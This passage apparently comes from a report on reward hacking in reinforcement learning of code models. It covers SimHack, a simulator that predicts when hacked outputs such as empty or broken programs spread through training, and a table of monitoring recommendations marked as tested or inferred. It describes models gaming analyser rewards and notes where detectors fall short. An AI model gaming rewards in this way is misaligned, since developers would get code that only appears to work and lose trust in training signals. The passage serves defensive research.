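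Their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities that an output for each prompt will be correct, a hack or something else, and doesn't train a language model. It draws a batch of outcomes, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from a few real runs. Because an outcome on one prompt can change the probabilities on others, the simulator can represent a hack spreading through the training set.

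Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and predicted eight unseen configurations of the larger one. The predicted median onset differed from the real one by 11.3% on average. Estimating it from five real runs of the same configuration gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run. The simulator also ranked the configurations by risk fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

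A model that hacked more often at the start didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Generating more outputs per prompt and ordering the prompts from easy to hard both made the onset come earlier. The effect of generating more outputs fits the earlier reasoning about rare empty files, since a larger group is more likely to contain one. Using the simulator to choose the order of prompts let Deng and colleagues train for 96.6% longer before the onset.

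SimHack hasn't been applied to rewards from static analysers. It could probably be adapted to empty or broken code, which a parse check and tests can label automatically. It would be much less useful for hidden vulnerabilities, since it needs a detector that recognises each hack. It also needs reference runs in which hacking occurs. A developer would want a warning long before half the outputs were hacks.

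### Which recommendations have been tested

Most of the advice on monitoring is inferred from how the failure works. The table separates the inferred advice from measures that researchers have tried in experiments.

| Recommendation | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Add functional tests to the analyser reward | Tested in training | Joint rates were higher than with the analyser alone in all nine of Yao and colleagues' comparisons |
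| Use a gate instead of a sum | Inferred | The worked example, since the training experiments don't compare the two directly |
| Accept a repair only if the program still passes its tests | Tested without training | Blyth and colleagues' repair loop |
| Run new tests on a reference solution | Tested without training | Rajan found that most generated tests failed this check |
| Monitor held-out tests that supply no reward | Partly tested | They revealed a decline in Le and colleagues' 3B run, but nobody used them to stop it |
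| Give the reward empty, stub and broken programs before training | Inferred | The formulas of published rewards |
| Track parse rate, length and required functions | Inferred | The kinds of degenerate output that researchers have reported |
| Use a second analyser as a warning sign | Inferred | Analysers often disagree, but can miss the same flaws |
| Predict the onset by simulation | Tested on other rewards | Deng and colleagues used loopholes in programming tasks |
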